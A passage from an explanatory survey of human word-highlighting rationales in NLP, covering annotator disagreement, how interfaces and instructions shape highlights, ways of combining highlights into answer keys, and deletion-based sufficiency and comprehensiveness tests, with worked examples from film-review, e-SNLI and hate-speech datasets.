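- Phase 2 repeated three of these versions and also asked some participants to mark words that supported the opposite label.
- Phase 3 changed the interface and the task. Some participants could drag the mouse over a whole phrase, while others had to click each word. Some of those who had to click received a request for "words" instead of "words and phrases".

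Participants were nearly unanimous about the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among any number of annotators, was 1 for six of the reviews in every condition and at least 0.8 for the other four. In the first two phases, mean alpha for the highlights was only 0.28 to 0.35 in the conditions that asked for one-sided reasons. It tended to be highest on short reviews and lowest on long or ambiguous ones.

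People given the same instructions also marked very different amounts of text. In one phase 1 condition, a quarter of the participants marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

The interface had a large effect on how much people highlighted. The median participant marked 14.2% of the words when dragging was possible and 5.7% when it was not, although people who couldn't drag could still click every word of a phrase. One review calls its film the "worst movie I have seen". All the participants in phase 3 who highlighted this review marked "worst". The whole phrase was marked by nine of the 18 who could drag, three of the 18 who had to click, and one of the 18 who had to click and were asked for "words". A model that marks all five words gets a token F1 of 1 on this phrase against a highlight of the whole phrase, and 0.33 against a highlight of "worst"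 alone.

Sullivan and colleagues suggest not letting annotators drag to highlight text if consistency matters most. But without dragging, alpha was still only 0.29 when annotators were asked for "words and phrases", compared with 0.38 when they were asked for "words", so the wording of the task probably mattered more than whether annotators could drag. However, 71% of the selections in the "words" condition were single words, often adjectives, and an adjective highlighted alone can easily lose its negation.

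### Negation, indirect remarks and the other side

One review calls a story "not very interesting". Two groups of 18 people marked reasons for both the positive and the negative label. Thirteen people in one group and 12 in the other marked these three words as a reason for the negative label. Two people in one group and three in the other marked "interesting" as a reason for the positive label. Across the ten reviews, more than 70% of each group marked at least one word as a reason for both labels.

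People also disagreed about how to mark indirect remarks. The review containing "worst movie" ends with a joke that the film would be worth watching only if all other films and television "had been destroyed". A few people in each condition marked most of that sentence, but most of those who had to click marked only "destroyed", which expresses no opinion of the film by itself.

The same review warns "Madsen fans", admirers of one of the actors, not to be drawn in. In each of two groups of 18 people, seven marked those two words as a hint of a positive opinion. In a third group, which was asked to mark words that would suggest the same opinion in other reviews, only two did.

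The median participant marked 3.5% to 4.8% of the words as reasons for the opposite label, compared with 10.3% to 12.9% for the chosen label. Ordinary highlights leave out this contrary evidence. Asking for it may have led some people to find reasons they would not otherwise have noticed. Agreement on these words was even lower, with alpha between 0.19 and 0.26.

Annotators also took about 2.5 times as long to label and highlight a review as to label it alone, and about 3.8 times as long when they marked both sides.

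### Asking for the most important words or for all of them

Some highlights are incomplete by design. Zaidan and colleagues asked for "the most important words and phrases", while Sen and colleagues, in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (2020), asked for "ALL words and phrases" that suggest the label. Annotators following the first instruction may leave a phrase unmarked because it is less important than the others, whereas those following the second should leave it unmarked only if they noticed no evidence in it. It is therefore fair to lower a model's precision for marking that phrase only under the second instruction.

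The wording alone seems to make little difference. Both requests were among the six versions of the instructions tested in phase 1 of Sullivan and colleagues' experiment. The median share of words marked ranged from 8.7% to 13.4%, and the differences were not statistically significant, even though two versions told people to aim for 10% to 20%. With only 18 people per version and such varied habits, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, when DeYoung and colleagues paid annotators to mark film reviews exhaustively, the annotators marked 19.1% of the text, so getting people to highlight thoroughly probably takes more than including the word "ALL" in the instructions.

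Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, had more success with a precise instruction, which told crowd workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the label. It was one of seven instructions in a study of 100 film-review sentences from SST and 100 questions about everyday knowledge from CoS-E, with three hand-picked workers for each text. On SST, it produced the shortest highlights, at 21% of the words, and the best agreement. Showing workers examples changed how much they marked but did not improve agreement. Most of these results did not hold on CoS-E.

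The removal test makes highlights more consistent, but not necessarily more complete. If a review calls a film "dreadful" and ends with "I wanted my money back", removing either phrase leaves the other, so a reader might remain just as confident that the review is negative. An annotator who applied the test literally could leave both unmarked.

The choice of instruction also affects which attribution method appears more plausible. Chiang and Lee scored several methods against the SST highlights, taking the highest Cohen's kappa each method reached with any of the three workers. The table shows two of them, the gradient method and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real text.

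| What the instruction asked for | Share of words marked | Kappa, gradient | Kappa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the sentiment | 36% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Parts critical for predicting the sentiment | 38% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Words whose removal would lower confidence | 21% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Supporting parts, with examples of long phrases | 45% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Integrated Gradients matches people better under the removal test and worse under the other three instructions, even though the classifier and sentences are the same. Readers therefore need to know which instruction the annotators received to interpret the final score, but this information is often missing. Chiang and Lee checked the documentation of the seven ERASER datasets and found that none gave both the detailed instructions and the workers' qualifications.

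### Evidence left out by mistake

Other highlights are incomplete because the annotator made an error. Bhat and colleagues give an example from e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. In the first sentence, a tired woman "takes a nap on her bed above the sheets and covers". The second, "A lady is lying in bed", is correctly labelled as following from the first. The annotators marked "lady" and "lying in bed" in the second sentence, but only "woman" and "nap" in the first, leaving out "bed".

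The marked words do not support the label, since a woman can nap on a sofa. The annotators left out "on her bed", which gives her location. e-SNLI's annotators were instructed to mark all the evidence, so this omission is their error. Bhat and colleagues' model did not mark the location either, and it predicted that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. That label would be reasonable for someone who had read only the marked words.

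A model gets a higher overlap score if it repeats the omission. A model that marks the same six words as the annotators has a token F1 of 1. If it adds "on her bed", its rationale becomes a better explanation, but its precision falls to 6/9 and its F1 to 0.80. Bhat and colleagues don't report how many e-SNLI highlights have gaps like this one.

Plain carelessness is easier to detect. Before they hand-picked their workers, Chiang and Lee recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website, based on how often earlier clients had approved their work. When the minimum approval rate was 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no marked words, although the instructions warned that blank ones would be rejected. Raising the minimum to 95% reduced this to about 1.7%. But at every level, some workers still marked only the first word, chose words apparently at random, or missed obvious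 evidence. Blank highlights are easy to reject automatically, but someone has to read a random one to tell it from an unusual opinion.

### Agreement on harder texts

Agreement also varies with the task. Brandl and Eberle use two datasets that are harder to annotate than film reviews. One of them, RaFoLa, contains 989 news articles, in which annotators looked for 11 signs of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. Two people marked the same 100 articles, and their highlights had an IoU of 0.73. Only one of them marked each of the other 889 articles, so agreement on those cannot be measured.

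Climate-Fever pairs claims about climate change with passages from Wikipedia. Two students recruited by Brandl and Eberle, along with one of the researchers, annotated 520 passages for 104 claims, marking words that support a claim separately from words that contradict it. Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged a kappa of 0.36. One claim is that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or period given. One of its passages mentions bears but not polar bears, so annotators had to decide whether the passage was about the claim before marking any words.

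0.73 and 0.36 are not directly comparable. Only kappa corrects for chance, and on Climate-Fever two people could choose the same word and still disagree about whether it supported or contradicted the claim. Brandl and Eberle also don't say whether the RaFoLa figure compares tokens or whole phrases. Agreement was probably higher on RaFoLa, but these figures don't show by how much.

Annotators also disagree for reasons other than difficulty. The kappa of 0.36 for Climate-Fever is slightly above most of the alphas for Sullivan and colleagues' film reviews, even though almost everyone chose the same label for those reviews. Both measures correct for chance, but Climate-Fever's three annotators received personal instruction and the film-review participants did not. That instruction may have made up for some of Climate-Fever's difficulty.

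Two studies disagree about whether people highlight more consistently on CoS-E or on sentiment data. Chiang and Lee found more agreement on CoS-E than on SST, and suggested that people share common sense more than they share tastes in films. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, found less agreement on CoS-E than on sentiment, and pointed out that common sense varies with a person's background. Chiang and Lee measured kappa and chose questions with clear answers, whereas Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues measured token F1 between people from different social groups. Either difference could explain the conflict.

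### Do social groups highlight differently?

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues tested whether highlights differ between social groups. They formed six groups by combining three ethnicities (Black, Latino and white) with two age ranges (35 or younger, and 38 or older). The analysis includes 744 people, who each annotated about ten texts. The texts were 480 customer-review sentences from the DynaSent dataset, 263 SST sentences and 500 CoS-E questions.

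One person from each group annotated each text, choosing a label and then marking the words that supported it. Since people who choose different labels are likely to mark different words, the researchers compared highlights only where all six annotators had chosen the same label. This left 209 texts from DynaSent, 152 from SST and 161 from CoS-E.

White annotators' highlights agreed somewhat better with those of the other groups, and younger Black annotators' highlights agreed less well, especially on the sentiment datasets. It is hard to know how much of this comes from group membership, because the analysis included no text highlighted by two annotators from the same group. Two younger white people might disagree with each other as much as either would with an older Black person.

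Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also extracted rationales from 16 fine-tuned models and compared them with each group's highlights. On the two sentiment datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity in every comparison but one of the six, white annotators on SST. Averaged over the models, token F1 was 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054.

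Differences in how much each group marked may explain much of this pattern. The table shows the average share of words marked.

| Annotators | DynaSent, older | DynaSent, younger | SST, older | SST, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 33.7% | 32.5% | 32.1% | 25.1% |
| Latino | 31.5% | 29.8% | 30.7% | 27.8% |
| White | 34.7% | 29.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% |

In all six comparisons, the age group that marked more words also matched the models better. Longer highlights raise F1 by chance, and the researchers set the length of the models' rationales to each group's average. Random marks would give an expected F1 of about 0.35 at 34.7% of the words and 0.29 at 29.1%. That difference, between older and younger white annotators on DynaSent, is as large as the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. The models' overall F1 of 0.29 is also close to the score for random marks.

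The amount each group highlighted didn't follow a stable pattern across datasets. Younger white annotators marked the least of any group on DynaSent and the most on SST. Different people annotated each dataset, and SST had only 26 annotators per group, so a few people who highlighted unusually much or little could shift a group's average.

The groups are also more clear-cut than real populations, because Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues excluded people whose description of their own ethnicity differed from the one in their Prolific profile. Many people recruited as Latino had described themselves as white. The study is therefore weak evidence for differences between groups, though they may well exist. A better test would correct for length and have at least two people from each group mark every text.

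### What more annotators and better instructions can fix

Extra annotators help with mistakes that people make independently. If one of three people clicks on random words, the other two can outvote that person. Extra annotators help less with omissions like "on her bed", because everyone may take the bed for granted. Asking annotators to reread only the words they marked and check whether the label still follows might catch these omissions.

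Individual differences in how much people mark tend to average out in larger groups. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many people marked each word under different versions of the instructions, then correlated the counts. With three people per version, the correlations were between 0.56 and 0.65. With 18, they were between 0.91 and 0.95. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how averaging over more people raises a correlation, gives a similar result. Starting from 0.60 with three people, it predicts this correlation for groups six times as large:

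*6 × 0.60 / (1 + 5 × 0.60) = 0.90*

Most of the difference between the small groups therefore came from the individuals in them, not from the wording of the instructions. When a dataset has three annotators per text, its highlights may depend heavily on who they are.

Averaging over more people makes the counts more precise, but it can't remove an influence that affects everyone in the same way, such as having to click instead of drag. Even with 18 people per condition, the counts from the interface with dragging correlated at only 0.76 to 0.84 with the counts from the two conditions without it. Researchers can make highlights more similar in length by changing the instructions or the interface, but they have to decide which length suits their purpose.

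Some disagreements are reasonable differences of judgement, such as whether "Madsen fans" hints at a positive opinion or whether a woman napping above the covers is "in bed". Using more annotators gives a better estimate of how opinion divides, and a dataset can preserve that division by recording the share of people who marked each word. Researchers could instruct annotators to treat such cases in one way, but the highlights would then reflect the researchers' rule instead of the annotators' own reasons.

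Asking the same people to mark a text again after a delay can help to distinguish differences of judgement from slips. If two people disagree and each repeats their earlier marks, they probably judge the text differently, but if their marks change, they may have been careless or undecided. Brandl and Eberle had their annotators mark three Climate-Fever claims again several weeks later, but three claims are too few to show how much of the disagreement was stable.

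## Scoring against annotators who disagree

When several people highlight the same text, researchers usually combine their highlights into one answer key before scoring a model. The model's score depends heavily on how researchers combine the highlights.

### Combining highlights into one key

Take a negative review of ten words: "Painfully slow, dull and clumsy, with a weak final act". Ann highlights "painfully slow, dull" (words 1 to 3), Ben highlights "slow, dull and clumsy" (words 2 to 5), and Cara highlights only "dull" and "weak" (words 3 and 8). There are four common ways to combine these:

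- The **majority** key contains the words that at least two of the three marked: "slow" and "dull".
- The **union** contains the six words that anyone marked.
- The **intersection** contains only "dull", which everyone marked.
- A **soft rationale** gives each word the share of people who marked it: 1 for "dull", 2/3 for "slow", 1/3 for each of the other four marked words, and 0 for the rest.

The table shows token F1 for three possible model rationales. For the soft rationale, weights replace the counts in the formula. The words "slow, dull and" have a total weight of 2, so the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67.

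| Scored against | Model marks "slow, dull and" | Model marks "dull" | Model marks all six words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Union | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Intersection | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Soft rationale | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Ann | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Ben | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Cara | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Average of the three people | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

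A different model scores highest on each of the first three keys, largely because the keys differ in length. Scoring against each annotator separately avoids having to choose a key, shows which annotators the model matches, and allows a comparison with how well the annotators agree with each other. Token F1 is 0.57 between Ann and Ben, 0.40 between Ann and Cara, and 0.33 between Ben and Cara, an average of 0.43. The model that marks "slow, dull and" therefore matches the annotators better, on average, than they match each other.

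The lengths of the union and the intersection also depend on the number of annotators. Suppose one person in three would mark "weak", and each person has a 5% chance of marking "with" by mistake. With three annotators, the union has a 70% chance of including "weak" and a 14% chance of including "with". With 20, it almost certainly includes "weak" and has a 64% chance of including "with". A majority key from 20 people would very probably leave out both words. Only the soft weights become more accurate as the group grows, approaching 0.33 for "weak" and 0.05 for "with".

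With two annotators, "majority" is ambiguous. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* keeps a word if at least half of the available annotators marked it, which gives the union of their marks when there are two. Requiring more than half would give the intersection.

### Soft rationales for hate speech

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues tested whether hate speech classifiers do better with soft rationales than with majority ones, using two datasets with different levels of agreement. HateXplain has three annotators per post, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights. (Mathew and colleagues, who built it, report 0.46 for labels.) For HateBRXplain, two experts labelled 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians as offensive or not, with an alpha of 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights.

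The team trained BERT-sized models with two existing methods. Supervised rational attention (SRA), a form of attention regularisation, penalises the classifier when its attention departs from the human highlights. In masked rationale prediction (MRP), the model first learns to predict which tokens people marked, with part of the highlighting as a hint, and then learns to label posts.

A soft rationale gives SRA a graded target. In the ten-word review, the target would be 0.33 of the attention on "dull", 0.22 on "slow" and 0.11 on each of the other four marked words. Mathew and colleagues had already used a graded target, but they calculated it with a softmax function, which gives every word some attention. A plain softmax would leave 28% of the attention on the four unmarked words, so they added a setting that concentrates attention on the marked ones.

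Muscato and colleagues compared majority ("hard") rationales with soft ones and with three "intermediate" forms: the union, a random sample of tokens, and the full text. They used hard metrics, which need a yes or no for each token, and soft metrics, which accept graded values. The table shows one metric of each kind. The soft column gives the best soft version, which was the same under both metrics in every row.

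| Dataset and method | Token F1, majority | Token F1, union | Token F1, soft | AUPRC, majority | AUPRC, union | AUPRC, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, SRA | 0.651 | 0.612 | 0.681 | 0.753 | 0.764 | 0.798 |
| HateXplain, MRP | 0.504 | 0.534 | 0.552 | 0.745 | 0.239 | 0.435 |
| HateBRXplain, SRA | 0.745 | 0.556 | 0.655 | 0.831 | 0.763 | 0.814 |
| HateBRXplain, MRP | 0.552 | 0.479 | 0.521 | 0.607 | 0.502 | 0.578 |

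They conclude that both hard and soft metrics favour softer forms. This seems right for SRA's labels. Soft accuracy, which is higher when a model divides its confidence between labels as the annotators did, rose from 0.644 to 0.702 on HateXplain and from 0.877 to 0.886 on HateBRXplain.

The results for agreement with human highlights are much more mixed. Counting IoU F1, soft rationales did better than majority rationales in only five of twelve comparisons, four of them on HateXplain. On HateBRXplain, the majority version of SRA had the best token F1, IoU F1 and AUPRC of any model. This may be partly because the dataset's two expert annotators mostly agree, which leaves little disagreement for soft weights to preserve.

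Even the wins on HateXplain are hard to interpret. The majority scores match those in the earlier SRA paper to three decimal places, which suggests that Muscato and colleagues reused them. If so, the soft versions may differ from the majority ones in more than the form of the rationale. The soft versions also mostly used soft labels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of soft highlights. The best IoU F1, 0.557, came from SRA trained on randomly sampled tokens. Muscato and colleagues count this among the softer forms, but a random sample does not represent disagreement among annotators.

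The choice of metric also affects how the versions rank. Across the roughly ten versions tested on HateXplain, IoU F1 and AUPRC had a correlation of only 0.01, so a version that did well on one was no more likely to do well on the other.

Muscato and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only BERT-based models and two hate speech datasets. They also used attention as the model's rationale, although attention may not reflect what the model relied on.

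### Union or intersection

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, compared the union and the intersection on HateXplain. They fine-tuned four small language models, three times each, with and without attention regularisation. They divided each model's label F1 with highlights by its F1 without them, so a ratio above 1 means the highlights helped. The last two columns of the table show the F1 with highlights, which is this ratio multiplied by the F1 without them.

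| Model | Ratio, union | Ratio, intersection | F1 reached, union | F1 reached, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pythia | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| ModernBERT | 1.22 | 1.14 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Kamp and colleagues take the higher ratios as a sign that disputed words help, and that several perspectives are better than one strict annotator. But the union has no advantage in the F1 scores themselves. The way highlights are combined cannot affect models trained without them, so those models should score the same in both comparisons, apart from random variation. Yet ModernBERT without highlights scored 0.499 in the union comparison and 0.547 in the intersection comparison, which left the union more room to show an improvement.

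A second test has a similar problem. The team trained the models to predict which tokens people had marked, then divided their token F1 by that of a baseline that gives every token the more common label. The ratios were 1.13 to 1.20 for the union and 1.04 to 1.06 for the intersection. But the baseline already scored about 0.86 on the intersection, compared with 0.65 on the union, so the intersection's ratio could not have exceeded about 1.16. For both, the models achieved between about a quarter and two-fifths of the possible improvement over the baseline.

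The union also did better on sufficiency for all four models. Kamp and colleagues calculate sufficiency by subtracting the model's confidence given the rationale alone from its confidence given the full text, so lower is better. The union's better scores are unsurprising, since a longer rationale is closer to the full text. The experiment shows that disputed words did no clear harm in training, but it doesn't show that they should count as correct when rationales are scored.

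### Noise or information

The choice of answer key depends partly on how one interprets disagreement between annotators. If a text has one correct set of reasons, and annotators depart from it through haste or error, their disagreement is noise. Majority voting then works well because it removes most independent mistakes.

The other view is that people can have different and equally legitimate reasons. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) describes this as the perspectivist position, which holds that annotations should record individual judgements rather than a consensus, because people differ in background and interpretation. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues likewise argue that what counts as a rationale is sometimes subjective. On this view, if a third of readers reliably give "weak" as a reason, a majority key is wrong to leave it out, and adding annotators makes the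 omission more certain.

Muscato and colleagues add a moral argument. Hateful posts and moderation errors do the most harm to marginalised groups, and an answer key based on majority votes may leave out the judgements of the people best able to recognise subtle abuse.

Neither view can be right about every disagreement. Some crowd workers mark words at random, and their highlights are not a perspective worth preserving. But careful readers also highlight different words. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) observes that most earlier work treats label variation as either signal or noise, and does not itself assign the variation wholly to either. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what an annotator believes the right label to be from how consistently the annotator expresses that belief, a distinction that also applies to highlights.

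One way to preserve differences between groups of annotators is to score a model against a separate key for each group. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, comparing three language models with the six groups from Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues on SST sentences and CoS-E questions. The models' highlights matched those of older white annotators best, a difference that a pooled key would have hidden. On SST, this group marked neither the most nor the fewest words, so highlight length alone probably doesn't explain the result there. But each group had only one annotator per text, so a group's key is a series of individual highlights.

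### What soft weights leave out

A soft rationale records how many people marked a word, but not why the others left it unmarked. In the ten-word review, "weak" has a weight of 1/3 because only Cara judged it to be a reason. If she had also clicked "with" by accident, that word would have the same weight. With only three annotators, we cannot tell a minority judgement from a slip by looking at the weights.

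Asking annotators to judge each other's highlights could help, because much of their apparent disagreement might come from words they left unmarked but would accept. The VariErrNLI dataset, which Sarumi and colleagues use, was built this way with written explanations instead of highlights. Four annotators labelled about 500 sentence pairs and wrote a reason for every label they chose. In a second round, they judged whether each reason, including their own, plausibly supported its label. If annotators judged highlights this way, Ann and Ben would probably accept "weak" as a reason for the negative label, although neither marked it, and everyone would reject "with".

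Asking people to rate rationales directly would not settle every case, because raters can also disagree. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate a model's rationales for 40 HateXplain posts from 1 to 5, and agreement was low. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the rationale included "joining", "bring", "real" and "women". Two people rated its plausibility 4, and the others rated it 3, 2 and 1.

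Soft weights also mix reasons for different labels. In another HateXplain post, an attack on supporters of immigration, two annotators chose "hateful" and one chose "offensive". Only the annotator who chose "offensive" marked the insult "idiot", and only the other two marked "illegal". The soft rationale gives "idiot" a weight of 1/3 and "illegal" 2/3, as if both were reasons for the same label. Muscato and colleagues present this post as a success for soft training because their soft model marked more of the annotators' words than the majority model did. The soft model marked exactly the nine words that at least one annotator had marked, but it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7, although two of the three annotators chose "hateful".

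A separate soft rationale for each label would fix the mixing if the dataset contained the necessary highlights. HateXplain often doesn't, because posts with a "normal" majority have no highlights. If one annotator found a post hateful and two found it normal, the dataset doesn't show which words led the first annotator to that label. Mathew and colleagues also excluded from their analysis the 919 posts on which all three annotators chose different labels.

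Annotators who choose the same label and highlight the same words may still have different reasons. In *LiTEx* (2025), Hong, Chen and colleagues give an example from e-SNLI in which two annotators marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other said that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Token F1 between their highlights is 1, and a soft rationale would show complete agreement.

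The researchers sorted the written explanations for 1,002 sentence pairs into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning or knowledge of social customs. Each pair had one label and three explanations, and 61.2% of the pairs had explanations of more than one kind. That figure covers all the pairs, whether or not the highlights matched, so it doesn't show how often annotators gave different reasons for identical highlights.

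## Testing human highlights on the classifier

Researchers can also test human highlights on a classifier. If the highlighted words contain the reasons for a label, a good classifier should choose that label from those words alone and become less certain of it when they are removed. Training a classifier to focus on those words should also improve it. Both kinds of test have given mixed results, partly because the tests have weaknesses.

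### Deleting words and measuring confidence

A deletion test runs the classifier on the full text, on the rationale alone, and on the text without the rationale. Carton and colleagues calculate two scores from *p*, the classifier's confidence in the label it chose for the full text:

*sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale alone))*

*comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the rationale))*

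Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The *max* means that a rise in confidence counts as no change.

The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how confident the classifier is when it receives no text at all. Some classifiers strongly favour one label even for an empty input. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale both scores:

*normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − S₀) / (1 − S₀)*

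*normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / C₁*

Here *S₀* is the sufficiency of an empty rationale, and *C₁* is the comprehensiveness of a rationale that covers the whole text.

Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.9 on the full text, 0.7 on the rationale alone, 0.6 on the text without the rationale, and 0.5 on an empty input. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.9 − 0.7), or 0.8, and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.6, or 0.3. An empty rationale would have a sufficiency of 1 − (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.6, so normalised sufficiency is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.5. Removing the whole text would lower confidence by 0.4, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75.

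The normalised values are fractions of the 0.4 by which the full text raises the classifier's confidence over an empty input. The rationale alone provides half of that rise, and deleting the rationale removes three-quarters of it. The original scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give the opposite impression, that the rationale is nearly sufficient but not very important.

### Human highlights on six datasets

Carton and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had systematically applied these measures to human rationales. Their 2020 comparison used six datasets (film reviews, SST, WikiAttack, e-SNLI, FEVER and MultiRC) and four types of model: two older methods, logistic regression and random forests, plus an LSTM (a recurrent network) and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT and the most accurate of the four.

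Human rationales often fell short on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. With RoBERTa, sufficiency was 0.77 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC, and comprehensiveness ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 across the datasets. On five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests.

Human highlights probably score higher on sufficiency with the weaker models because those models' confidence has less room to fall, rather than because the highlights suit them better. If a model is 0.55 confident on the full text and 0.5 on an empty input, even an empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.95. Comprehensiveness showed the reverse pattern, with very low scores for the older models, probably for the same reason.

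Normalisation also changed some comparisons between labels. In WikiAttack, the nearly empty rationales for comments without an attack looked more sufficient than those for attacks before normalisation, but barely more informative than an empty input afterwards. In FEVER, normalisation removed most of the difference in comprehensiveness between highlights that refuted a claim and those that supported one, which had scored lower. A similar difference remained in the film reviews, where deleting the highlights affected negative labels more than positive ones.

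### Bad highlights and misleading scores

A low score can mean that the annotator left something out or that the classifier handled good evidence badly. Carton and colleagues give two examples of each.

| Text | Human highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | What they blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage supports the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 | The sentence with the date, but not the one with the title | 0.005 | 0.224 | The highlight |
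| A Wikipedia comment contains two insults | One of them | 1.0 | 0.001 | The highlight |
| A man "sits on a couch" in one sentence and is "laying down" in the next | "sits" and "laying" | 0.002 | 0.999 | The measure |
| A friendly Wikipedia comment contains no attack | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 | The measure |

In the first example, the marked sentence begins with "It", so the evidence does not identify the album. RoBERTa's confidence fell by 0.995 without the title. A model that also marked the sentence containing the title would lose precision.

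The second highlight covers only one of the two insults. That is enough to justify the label, but deleting the highlighted insult barely changes the classifier's confidence because the other one remains. Leaving the other insult unhighlighted matters mainly for moderation.

The third case is less clear than it looks in the table. Carton and colleagues think "sits" and "laying" should be enough to establish a contradiction, and that the classifier failed because it hadn't learned this. But the two sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same man at the same time, and the highlight leaves out "man" and "couch". The annotator may have taken them for granted, like the annotators who left out "on her bed".

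In the last example, the rationale is empty, so its sufficiency depends entirely on how strongly the classifier favours "no attack". Normalised sufficiency is 0, which is more accurate but still unfair to the annotator, who had nothing to mark. Some labels are based on the absence of evidence, which a highlight cannot show.

These four cases illustrate the problem but do not show how common each kind of failure is. Someone would have to read the texts to find out, because neither score identifies the cause of a failure.

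### Redundant and interdependent words

A rationale that covers the entire text is perfectly sufficient, so high sufficiency doesn't rule out useless words. To look for them, Carton and colleagues deleted a random share of each highlight, from none of it to all of it in steps of 5%. At each step, they recalculated both normalised scores and averaged them over several random deletions. They call the results fidelity curves. How fast each score drops suggests what kind of words the highlight contains:

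| What the highlight is like | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief: each word adds something | Drops fast | Drops fast |
| Redundant: several words give the same evidence | Drops slowly | Drops fast |
| Padded with irrelevant words | Drops slowly | Drops slowly |
| Interdependent: words work only in combination | Drops fast | Drops slowly |

Suppose an annotator highlights both "dreadful" and "I wanted my money back" in the film review. Removing one phrase from the highlight hardly changes sufficiency, because the other phrase remains. But comprehensiveness drops, because the removed phrase is now part of the unmarked text and is enough to reveal the label. If "not" is removed from a highlighted "not good", sufficiency drops because the remaining "good" is misleading, while comprehensiveness hardly changes because "not" alone adds little to the unmarked text.

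Highlights were mostly redundant in SST, WikiAttack and especially the film reviews. Those in e-SNLI and MultiRC were more interdependent, which makes sense because their labels depend on the relation between two pieces of text. Both of FEVER's scores dropped fast. Carton and colleagues describe this as a sign of irrelevant words, but by their own scheme it indicates brevity.

Low recall on film reviews may therefore just mean that the classifier needed only some of the evidence. On e-SNLI, a highlighted word missing from the rationale is more likely to be a real omission.

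### Readers who see only the highlights

A fall in confidence doesn't always change the label, so Carton and colleagues also measured RoBERTa's accuracy on highlights alone, both after training on full texts and after training on highlights. On four of the six datasets, at least one version was more accurate on highlights than RoBERTa was on the full text. MultiRC and SST had almost the same sufficiency, but switching from full texts to highlights raised accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST. By this test, human highlights were good on FEVER, MultiRC and the film reviews, mixed on e-SNLI, and poor on SST and WikiAttack.

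Some of the benefit of training on highlights may come from how people made them. Under e-SNLI's marking rules, only pairs labelled "neither" have no highlights in the first sentence, so a classifier could learn to recognise that label without using the words in the second. The annotators knew the label before they marked anything, so their choice of highlights can reveal it, just as a selector can encode the label in the words it selects.

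People do very well with highlights alone. Jain and colleagues showed crowd workers parts of 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC passages and asked them to choose the label. Three people judged each extract, and the majority vote determined its label. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| What people saw | Correct, film reviews | Correct, MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 99% | 87% |
| Best FRESH rationale, continuous | 92% | 69% |
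| Best FRESH rationale, scattered words | 87% | 65% |
| Random continuous passage | 84% | 65% |
| Random scattered words | 65% | 58% |

The 99% for human highlights is less impressive beside the 84% for random passages. Film reviewers repeat their opinions so often that almost any long passage is enough to predict the label, and the human rationales in these reviews covered about 30% of the text. The highlights made a larger difference on MultiRC, where they beat random passages by 22 percentage points and FRESH's best rationales by 18.

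These results contradict those of Carton and colleagues less than they seem to. On film reviews, RoBERTa also chose labels well from the highlights, though its confidence changed. People can understand ungrammatical fragments and fill in what they leave out, such as what "it" refers to. Human highlights are therefore good evidence of what convinces a reader, but weaker evidence of what a particular classifier needs.

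### Fragments unlike the training data

Classifiers normally train on complete texts. A highlight such as "sits laying" is unlike anything in the training data, and so is a review with its main complaints cut out. If the classifier's confidence falls on such an input, the cause may be the lost evidence or just the strange input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that such tests should use altered texts similar to those in the classifier's training data. One way to do this is to also train the classifier on copies of its training texts with random words hidden.

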